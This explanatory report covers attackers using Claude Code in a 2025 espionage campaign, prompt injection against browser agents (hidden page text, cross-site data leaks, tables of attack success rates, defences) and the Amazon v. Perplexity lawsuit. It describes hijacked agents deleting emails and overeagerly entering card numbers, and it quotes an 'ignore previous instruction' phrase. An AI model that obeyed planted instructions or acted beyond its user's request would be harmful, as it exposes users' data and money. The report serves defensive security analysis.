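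Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the attackers lied about who they were, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Their sustained activity eventually triggered detection, which may be why they had already broken into at least one organisation before Anthropic caught them. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later expanded its detection systems and began working on ways to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

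### The dispute over the espionage report

Outside security researchers objected that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence and had overstated how autonomous the attack was.

The first objection is hard to answer from the report. Security companies often publish "indicators of compromise", traces such as internet addresses that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none for this campaign. It also named no victims and didn't explain why it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. It may have had good reasons, such as protecting the victims, but outsiders had to take its word for the attribution and the 80–90% figure.

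The objection about autonomy depends partly on what the percentage measures. Anthropic based it on the speed and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, and argued that a sustained rate of several operations per second proved the model was working autonomously. That rate does show that nobody was typing each request. But conventional hacking software can also work that fast, and Anthropic says the attackers relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source security programs. Once Claude had started these programs, they may have done some of the work credited to Claude.

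The share also depends on whether one counts time or decisions. In the two examples for which Anthropic gives times, people accounted for between 1% and 14% of the total time. They made a much larger share of the important decisions, since they picked the targets and approved the main steps.

These objections give little reason to doubt that the campaign happened, but they make the 80–90% figure a rough estimate at best. Anthropic also stood to gain from the story, since it sells Claude to security teams and argued in the same report that they need it. But it also admitted that spies had used its product, and it voluntarily disclosed the agent's errors.

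A month earlier, OpenAI had described the misuse of its own models in much less dramatic terms. WSFL-TV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’* reported that Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, said every case the company had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities". Anthropic's account is partly consistent with this, because the attackers it described also used familiar methods. The companies disagree largely about whether doing familiar things with far less labour counts as a fundamental change.

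Anthropic has since shared more technical evidence. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes indicators of compromise for several newer cases. This partly answers the first objection, but not for the 2025 campaign.

### One person doing the work of a team

Reducing the labour an attack takes can matter a great deal, even if the methods are old. Klein said that "a single individual" could now do what might once have taken a team of sophisticated attackers. Anthropic argues that agents lower the cost of an attack while the possible payoff stays about the same, so it becomes worthwhile to attack organisations that criminals would previously have ignored.

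Suppose an attack has a one in ten chance of earning a $75,000 ransom, or $7,500 on average. If it takes $20,000 worth of skilled labour, a criminal would lose money on average. If an agent cuts the cost to $2,000, it becomes profitable. A small clinic that was safe because attacking it was unprofitable would then lose that protection.

In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a French-speaking activist acting alone used Claude in the spring to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the companies that supplied their software. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, took records of party members and donors, and built a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The people listed there had no say in how the parties stored their data or in what the agent did.

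Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the espionage campaign. At OpenAI, AI systems sort almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said ChatGPT Work found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and spent another hour addressing them. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026.

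Finding a weakness helps defenders only if they fix it before someone exploits it. Once a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that a fix "only protects you once you've installed it". An organisation with no security staff may take weeks to install it.

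AI companies have taken different approaches to giving defenders a head start. In April 2026 OpenAI planned to offer its stronger security models to a wide range of vetted defenders, including smaller providers of critical infrastructure, while Anthropic favoured tighter restrictions, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). By August OpenAI said that some open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only a few months behind the best models in security abilities. If so, restricting the strongest models gives defenders a few months to prepare, which is most useful if many of them can use those models.

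### Has the agents' share grown?

In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agents to help them develop malicious software. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models.

In September Google described an attacker who had used agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials, all in under six hours. But Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

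On 16 November, Google reported that it had, for the first time, identified attackers using language models to find and exploit vulnerabilities with no person involved, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The system worked from newly published security fixes and launched attacks without asking for approval, whereas a person had made that decision in the espionage campaign a year earlier.

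The evidence came from an exposed server that also held stolen data. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google didn't say how many organisations were affected or establish that the system had stolen the data. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, nevertheless told Information Age that the attackers had automated the whole process of breaking into organisations. Google also used the finding to promote its AI security service.

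Current automated attacks tend to be fast but easy to notice. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, also suggests that agents are doing more. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of just giving advice. Anthropic had documented this in one state-sponsored group in November 2025, and by September had found it in every class of attacker it investigated. Two members of one espionage group were undergraduates. A criminal group stole login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

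So agents' share of the work has probably grown in the most automated attacks, and more kinds of people now carry them out. It's unclear how much their share has grown, because Anthropic published no later percentage to compare with the 80–90%. The company also chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. According to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), for example, OpenAI's February 2026 report was mostly about scams and influence campaigns in which models drafted and translated text.

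Several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's cases came from operations in which a person directed every step, so more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more damage per attack. Across the cases, people still generally chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

Attackers have also found ways to make bans less effective. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials customers use to access a model and pay for it, so the activity looked like that of the keys' legitimate owners. In other cases of stolen AI access, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in one day, according to Help Net Security. The system that Google found in November ran partly on locally installed models, whose use an AI company can't monitor or ban.

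## Browser agents and instructions hidden in web pages

The attackers who used Claude Code gave it instructions directly. In prompt injection, an attacker leaves instructions where someone else's agent will read them. Browser agents are especially exposed because they read pages written by strangers while logged in as their users.

When an agent opens a page, the harness adds the page's contents to the same conversation as the user's request. The harness labels them as a tool result, but nothing forces the model to treat labeled text only as information rather than as instructions. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* explains that an attacker never needs access to the box where the user types.

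Anthropic says browsing makes the problem worse because hostile text can come from any page, advert or embedded document, and because a hijacked browser agent can do many things, such as filling in forms and downloading files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also notes that one text planted on a public page can affect any agent that reads it.

### A planted recommendation

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to find the best kettle for under $50, and the agent opens three product pages. The seller of the third kettle has written, in pale grey type at the bottom of the page, that AI assistants should recommend it above all others. The model reads this sentence along with the price and the reviews. It may ignore the sentence or warn the user, but it may also rank the third kettle first, and the user would then see no sign that the seller influenced the recommendation.

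The harm here is small. The user gets a slightly worse kettle and two honest sellers lose a sale. But someone could also plant an instruction to reveal something the agent has read elsewhere, such as the user's address from an email.

### Why the browser's own protection fails

A browser's same-origin policy stops a program running on one site from reading another site's data, so a shop open in one tab can't read the email open in the next. The policy doesn't stop people from copying an address from an email and pasting it into a form, because they have decided to share it.

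An agent can copy and paste in the same way. It reads the email, keeps the contents in its conversation and later types them into the shop's form. The shop's program never reads the email, so the browser has nothing to block. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five browsers with agents and found that all five sometimes carried private data from one site to another.

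A browser agent can pass text from one site to another even without an attacker. In one of the paper's examples, a page displays part of another site inside a frame. The user asks the agent to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box. The agent includes the framed content in its summary, so the outer site receives text from the inner one.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. Four gave attackers a way around the same-origin policy, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work. In one such attack, which they carried out on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, a website stole information from another site embedded in it.

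Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the policy to cover agents, and Wang and colleagues built a version of this. Their program labels each piece of data with the site it came from and keeps the label when the model rewrites the data. If the agent is about to enter the data on a different site, the program stops it and asks the user. This eliminated violations in their tests and slowed the agent by 2–6%.

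The weakness is that this depends on the user's answer to a warning. Ordinary errands would set off the warning too, since returning a kettle, for example, means copying an order number from an email to a shop's website. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and people might treat these warnings the same way. But a warning that the agent is about to give a shop something from the user's email is at least easier to understand than a line of code.

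### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic has published the most figures, starting in August 2025 with the pilot of its browser agent, then called Claude for Chrome. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in Anthropic's own tests.

| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 test cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025: an automated attacker with 100 tries per test environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
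| July 2026: attacks by professional testers, ten tries in each of 129 environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| The same July 2026 test | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |

In one successful attack on the pilot version, Anthropic sent an email claiming that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails. Willison (2025) called even the 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate".

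The later figures look far better, but they depend heavily on the attacks used. In August 2026 Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 again, using stronger attacks from professional testers. With the best safeguards available in November 2025, the attack success rate was 16.7%, about twelve times the 1.4% reported that November. The tests differed in several ways, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but 1.4% was far too low as an estimate of a skilled attacker's chance of success.

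The July figures also show that a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to hijack. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. With the safeguards, no attacks succeeded against either model.

Less evidence is available on other companies' browsers. VentureBeat, discussing Anthropic's figures from February 2026, described Anthropic as the only AI developer that published such numbers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no safety evaluation or outside test of Comet, the Perplexity browser that is the subject of a lawsuit by Amazon, though Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection.

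Outside security companies have shown that attacks on these browsers can work. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported that LayerX got several browsers, including Atlas and Comet, to bypass their safeguards. In August 2026, Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on five products: Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft's Edge. The user only had to send the agent to the page, and some of the products' makers declined to fix the problem, according to Callahan. Because a demonstration needs only one success, these results don't provide a rate to compare with Anthropic's.

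A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan allows a comparison between developers. It contains 1,130 attacks found in a competition that worked on several models. The tasks include coding and operating a computer, so it isn't purely a browser test. When Anthropic ran it, an attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single try, the chance was 0.2% against Opus 5 and 3.1% against Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others as their makers offered them to customers, so this difference doesn't seem to favour Claude.

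### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex in July 2026. The test had 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, and Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking private data, committing financial fraud or giving away a password.

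| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The 5.83% is 42 successes in 720 attempts, too many to attribute to chance. But the test is a poor measure of how much auto mode helps Claude, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. Auto-review made a much bigger difference to Sol, cutting successful attacks by more than two-thirds.

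The result is also a poor guide to either company's browser product, because Trajectory Labs connected both agents to Chrome through its own software, without the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their browser extensions. Anthropic therefore describes the results as a measurement of the underlying model. OpenAI's extension might have stopped some of the 42 attacks. Sol did worse on tasks that used a browser through screenshots, where the missing safeguards would matter. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

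Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models in the comparison. An attacker who could study Opus 5 and revise the attacks might have done better. A score of zero across 72 scenarios also doesn't rule out a weakness in as many as 4% of similar scenarios.

### The program around the model

In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran seven models in six open-source harnesses for browser agents to measure how much depends on the harness. The tasks included prompt injection and deceptive page design, and each attack had a harmless twin that required the same clicks and typing. If an agent carried out neither the attack nor its twin, the researchers didn't credit it with resisting the attack, since it may have been unable to use the page.

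GPT-4o resisted 84% of attacks in the Agent-E harness but only 43% in Skyvern 2.0. Across all the models, prompt injection succeeded 8% of the time in Skyvern 1.0 and 40% of the time in Skyvern 2.0. Skyvern 2.0 completed more tasks than any other harness, including more of the tasks set by attackers.

In these harnesses, 36% of the prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's November test of its own browser extension, the rate for the same model was 1.4%. The attacks were different, but a developer who chose Opus 4.5 for its published score and used it in one of these harnesses would have had less protection than the score suggested.

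Some of the failures occurred without planted instructions. Wu and colleagues added a credit card field to a form for choosing courses, with no text urging agents to fill it in, and agents often entered the card number. In several harnesses, the empty field worked about as well as an explicit attack. The researchers suggest that phrases like "ignore previous instruction" can alert a model whose safety training included them, whereas an empty field looks like part of the task. The failure is therefore closer to an overeager action than to a hijacking, and a filter that looks for hostile text wouldn't catch it.

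Removing irrelevant parts of a page before the model read it helped, as did reminding the model of the user's request when it planned its next step. Agent-E split the work between several models, and the one that planned the steps received only a summary from another. When the planning model was also given the user's original words, it stopped 44% of the remaining attacks, up from 19%.

Most of the models in the study were old by November 2026, so its attack success rates are probably too high for current products. The differences it found between harnesses should hold up longer. The two commercial agents did better than most of the open-source harnesses. Prompt injection succeeded 14% of the time against Google's agent and 17% against Anthropic's, both running small, cheap models.

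### Four kinds of defence

Anthropic trains Claude on simulated pages with planted instructions and rewards it for refusing to follow them. When a new attack works, the company adds it to a library for training later models. But a bigger library doesn't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of a small model, one on 7,132 attacks from one automated tool and the other on 4,282 from another. Attacks that neither copy had seen then hijacked the first copy in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks and the second in up to 11. The researchers think the larger collection contained mostly rewordings of a few tricks.

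**Screening** uses a separate program to scan each page for planted instructions before the model acts on it. A program that removes everything suspicious can also remove content the user needs. In one test from the same report, an agent with such a filter finished only 16% of its users' tasks. Anthropic's scanner instead warns Claude to be suspicious of the page. Microsoft uses spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart from instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

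Since August 2026, Claude in Chrome has been able to work without asking its user to approve every step. The classifier from auto mode checks its actions instead. Claude still asks before some steps, such as downloading a file, entering sensitive information or opening a financial site.

**Limits on sites and accounts.** A company can give Claude a list of approved sites and block the rest. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* advises individuals to set up a separate browser profile with no access to their bank, health or government accounts. It also strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, medical information or work accounts with sensitive data. These precautions limit what a hijacked agent can do, but they also take away some of the product's appeal, because Anthropic promotes it partly on its ability to use people's existing logins.

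The last two defences would not stop the planted kettle recommendation, because the agent only gives bad advice and never takes a sensitive step or opens an account. The user therefore depends on training and screening.

### Two hundred hostile pages

When Anthropic reported the 1.4% figure in November 2025, it warned that even a 1% success rate "represents meaningful risk". If an agent meets 200 hostile pages, and each has an independent 1% chance of hijacking it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200).

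| Success rate per page | Expected successes in 200 pages | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 22 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 0.08% | 0.16 | 15% |

Real attacks aren't independent. If all 200 pages carried the same text and the agent always reacted to it the same way, there would be a 99% chance that no attack succeeded and a 1% chance that all 200 did. The average would still be two successes.

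The results of Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 fell between these extremes. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, an attacker's first try succeeded 17.8% of the time. VentureBeat reported that the success rate after 200 tries was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Some situations evidently resisted every attempt, because if the tries had been independent, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded well before the 200th.

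Most web pages contain no attack, so few people's agents will read 200 hostile pages soon. But if a company ran agents for a million people, each agent read 20 pages a day, and one page in 10,000 was hostile, the agents would read 2,000 hostile pages a day. If 1% of those attacks succeeded, 20 agents would be hijacked every day.

### Can anyone solve it?

Many security researchers think developers can make prompt injection rarer but can't eliminate it. An agent has to read a page to use it, and the page's instructions and information are written in the same language. A sentence such as "Enter your order number below" is an instruction from a stranger, but an agent returning a kettle needs to follow it. The model has to judge which instructions serve its user, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that it misjudges. Brave says running the model on the user's own computer doesn't help,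 because it still reads untrusted text. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) argues that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable when an agent can reach someone's bank, email and work systems. Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent, wants developers to build specialised agents whose limits are fixed in ordinary code, so that a web page can't override them by manipulating the model.

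The Decoder wrote in its headline about the July results that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers. With auto mode on, none of the attacks in the 129 environments worked. Anthropic argues that its two added safeguards fail independently, because one examines incoming text and the other examines outgoing actions, so an attacker has to defeat both. It also points out that its tests favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up and risk detection if they keep trying.

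These are good reasons to expect far fewer successful attacks than in 2025, but they don't show that anyone has solved the problem. The same system card warns that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones, as Opus 4.5 did. Within weeks of Fable 5's release, Anthropic reported that 0.3% of attacks had succeeded against it with both safeguards running, though only in low-severity scenarios. In November PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider in simulated office work. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but even one working attack shows that a model isn't immune.

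A failure rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable for an agent that compares kettles but far too high for one with access to a bank account. For now, users largely have to decide which tasks are worth the risk. Anthropic tells them on its help page, "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude", including purchases and messages. The page includes no exception for actions an attacker caused with hidden text.

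## Amazon v. Perplexity: may an agent shop where the store forbids it?

A browser agent can cause a dispute even when it does exactly what its user asked and no attacker is involved. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, the startup that makes the Comet browser, because Comet's agent was shopping in customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The dispute is about whether a customer's permission is enough for an agent to use the account when the store forbids it.

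The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that in August 2026 the case produced the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether agents can legally use websites on people's behalf. Perplexity won the appeal, but the court decided it on a different point, so it is still unsettled whether an agent may shop where the store forbids it.

### How Comet shops

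Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome and Safari do. The ruling depends on how Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, works. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon.

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step, such as clicking on a particular kettle, and send back an instruction.
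4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers choose the steps, but Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's computer. The clearest description of this arrangement was in a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and others, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The judges found that description consistent with what both companies had told them.

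When a browser requests a page, it sends a short text, called a user-agent string, that names the browser. Amazon wanted Perplexity to use this text to show when the Assistant was active, which would also have let Amazon block it. Perplexity declined, and Amazon accuses it of disguising the Assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser.

### The suit and the injunction

Amazon says Perplexity broke a 2024 agreement between the two companies to pause shopping by Perplexity's agents, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. In August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet. Amazon says Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. On 31 October Amazon formally demanded that Perplexity stop, and on 4 November it sued.

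The original suit relied on two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 and a similar Californian law. The CFAA is a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected.

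On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She considered it a close question, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted by Courthouse News. On this view, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the store.

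Chesney had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures offered to bring people's social media accounts together in one place, and Facebook users gave it their passwords. The company carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that Facebook could withdraw the company's access even though the users had agreed to it. No court had applied that rule to AI agents before, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

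The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit put it on hold on 17 March while Perplexity appealed, so people could keep using Comet to shop on Amazon (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

### Who accessed Amazon?

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Both remarks appear in a news report carried by Stockopedia.

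The court vacated, or cancelled, the injunction on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion first defined "access" as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Perplexity's servers never enter Amazon's, because they communicate only with the user's computer.

The court also rejected the idea that Perplexity accesses Amazon through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the court held that the Assistant is a tool, however advanced. The user therefore accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. The claim under California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but it also applies to the person who gains access or causes it.

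This last step is the easiest to dispute. The CFAA counts companies as persons, so calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle whose tool it is. The user decides to buy a kettle, but software on Perplexity's servers determines each click. Amazon had argued that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, even if the traffic passes through the user's computer, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025). The court had to decide whether the purchase decision or the selection of clicks mattered, and it chose the purchase decision.

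The court also made this choice because US courts interpret truly ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused, and this applies to the CFAA even in civil cases. If Perplexity's access to Amazon violated the CFAA, its users could be guilty of helping. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to criminalise people who shop with an AI-assisted browser.

The concern for users is reasonable, but the court's interpretation doesn't fully protect them. If users are the ones who access Amazon, and Amazon forbids access with an unapproved agent, Amazon could argue that the users lack authorisation. In a comment on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Perplexity's users. The judges' remarks about Congress suggest that they would be reluctant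 to allow such claims, but they didn't rule on the question.

The two courts also disagreed about whether Amazon needed an injunction.

| Question | District court, March 2026 | Appeals court, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who accesses Amazon's computers? | Perplexity, through Comet | The user, with the Assistant's help |
| Can Amazon refuse an agent that the customer has permitted? | Probably yes | Not decided |
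| Would Amazon suffer irreparable harm without an injunction? | Yes | Amazon's evidence was weak |
| What would serve the public interest? | An injunction | No injunction, because it would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology |

### Four earlier cases

*Power Ventures* looks very similar to the dispute over Comet, since in both cases users gave a company access to their accounts and the website objected. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the two cases mainly by how the software worked. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The 2016 *Power Ventures* decision also focused on authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook.

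The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. A district court found that the extension wasn't accessing Meta's servers. The Assistant does more than the extension, because it clicks and buys. But Perplexity's servers, like the extension, don't contact Amazon's website directly.

*Van Buren* and *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) narrowed the CFAA. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access if they enter files or databases that are off limits to them, but not if they use information for an improper purpose when they are entitled to see it. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit held that a company that copied public LinkedIn pages hadn't accessed them "without authorization".

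Neither case clearly settles how a court would decide the question of permission in the Comet case. *Van Buren* was about a person using their own access, and *hiQ* was about pages that anyone could read. Comet enters password-protected accounts with the account holder's consent but against Amazon's wishes.

An analysis published by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, argues that the district court overlooked *Van Buren*. On this reading, Amazon is really complaining that Comet didn't identify itself as Amazon's conditions require, and breaking a website's conditions isn't hacking. The argument is persuasive about Comet's failure to identify itself but less so about the technical barrier Amazon put up in August 2025, because getting past a barrier is more like entering somewhere off limits than ignoring a rule is.

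*hiQ* also shows that a company that wins under the CFAA may still lose for breach of contract. After hiQ won on appeal, a district court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying pages and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

### Amazon's case

Amazon's first concern is security. In its October letter, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. According to PPC Land, the lawsuit cited press reports that attackers could hijack the Assistant to steal data, and that the Assistant would follow a link in an obvious phishing email and ask the user for bank details. Amazon also argued that it couldn't manage these risks if Perplexity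 hid when an agent was in an account.

LayerX and Zenity Labs both demonstrated attacks that worked on Comet, so the danger is real. But the appeals court found that Amazon had limited evidence of risk to itself. To justify an injunction, Amazon had to show that it was likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case ended, and proving that someone can hijack Comet doesn't show that.

Amazon's second concern is the customer's experience. Comet didn't offer to add items to a pending delivery, which can save time and packaging. It also might not choose the best product or price. The court considered this harm abstract. Customers may blame Amazon if they receive the wrong item, but they would probably blame the Assistant for a poor choice, since they chose to use it.

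Amazon argues more broadly that a business should be able to decide who deals with its customers. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in Amazon's view should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. When Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, it argued that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

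Amazon follows a version of this rule itself. It told reporters that its own agent for buying from other stores identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. This makes Amazon's position more consistent, though a brand may fail to opt out because it doesn't know the agent is selling its products.

### Perplexity's case

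Perplexity says people have a right to use whatever AI they want. It compares the Assistant to Safari, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout without making Apple a visitor to the store. The customer owns the account, picks the software and asks for the purchase.

Perplexity also thinks Amazon wants to protect its advertising. Agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon, Perplexity said. Yona reports in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* that Amazon disputes this. But Amazon also has its own shopping agents, so it has a commercial reason to exclude competitors even if its security concerns are sincere.

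Several civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, asked the court to reject Amazon's interpretation of the law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation said the ruling was right legally and technically, because users operate the tool. These groups have good reason to worry about a broad interpretation. If a website could make it a hacking offence to use any software it doesn't want, it could threaten researchers and others who use other software to read its pages.

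Perplexity's argument about choice is stronger against a ban than as a defence of hiding the agent, because customers could still choose the Assistant freely if it identified itself to Amazon. Amazon would then block it, though, so in practice identifying the agent would have ended the service. A law could require agents to identify themselves while limiting a store's right to turn them away, but neither hacking law in this case does that.

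Goldman sees a similar difficulty. Websites need to be able to refuse hostile traffic, but they tend to claim more control than they need. If courts always enforced a website's stated wishes, people would have to check for permission before ordinary browsing.

### A narrow ruling

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the appeals court wrote. It decided only that, on the evidence available at an early stage, Amazon was unlikely to prove access under two laws. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the Assistant does.

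A different design could lead to a different result. OpenAI says its ChatGPT agent runs the browser on a remote computer, so a machine that doesn't belong to the user contacts the store. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk when their traffic doesn't pass through the user's computer. Yet the customer asks for the same kettle either way, and the store faces much the same dangers. It is odd for so much to depend on where the browser runs, but this may be hard to avoid under a law about entering computers.

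An agent's degree of autonomy could also matter. The court noted that the Assistant can't work entirely independently, because it needs directions from the user as well as instructions from Perplexity. If a personal agent noticed an email about a broken kettle and ordered a new one without being asked, it would be harder to describe as the user's tool, since the user might not know it had visited the store.

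### Since August

The August ruling did not dismiss any of Amazon's claims, although some later reports said it did. On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal with a larger group of judges. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continued in the district court.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the complaint used contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The August decision relied on an account of what Perplexity's servers do. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted Amazon's, the court's main reason for ruling against it would no longer apply.

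Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. The appeals court's reasoning may explain why. If the user of the Assistant is the one who accesses Amazon, then employees who use it there are accessing Amazon themselves, not just supplying a tool to others.

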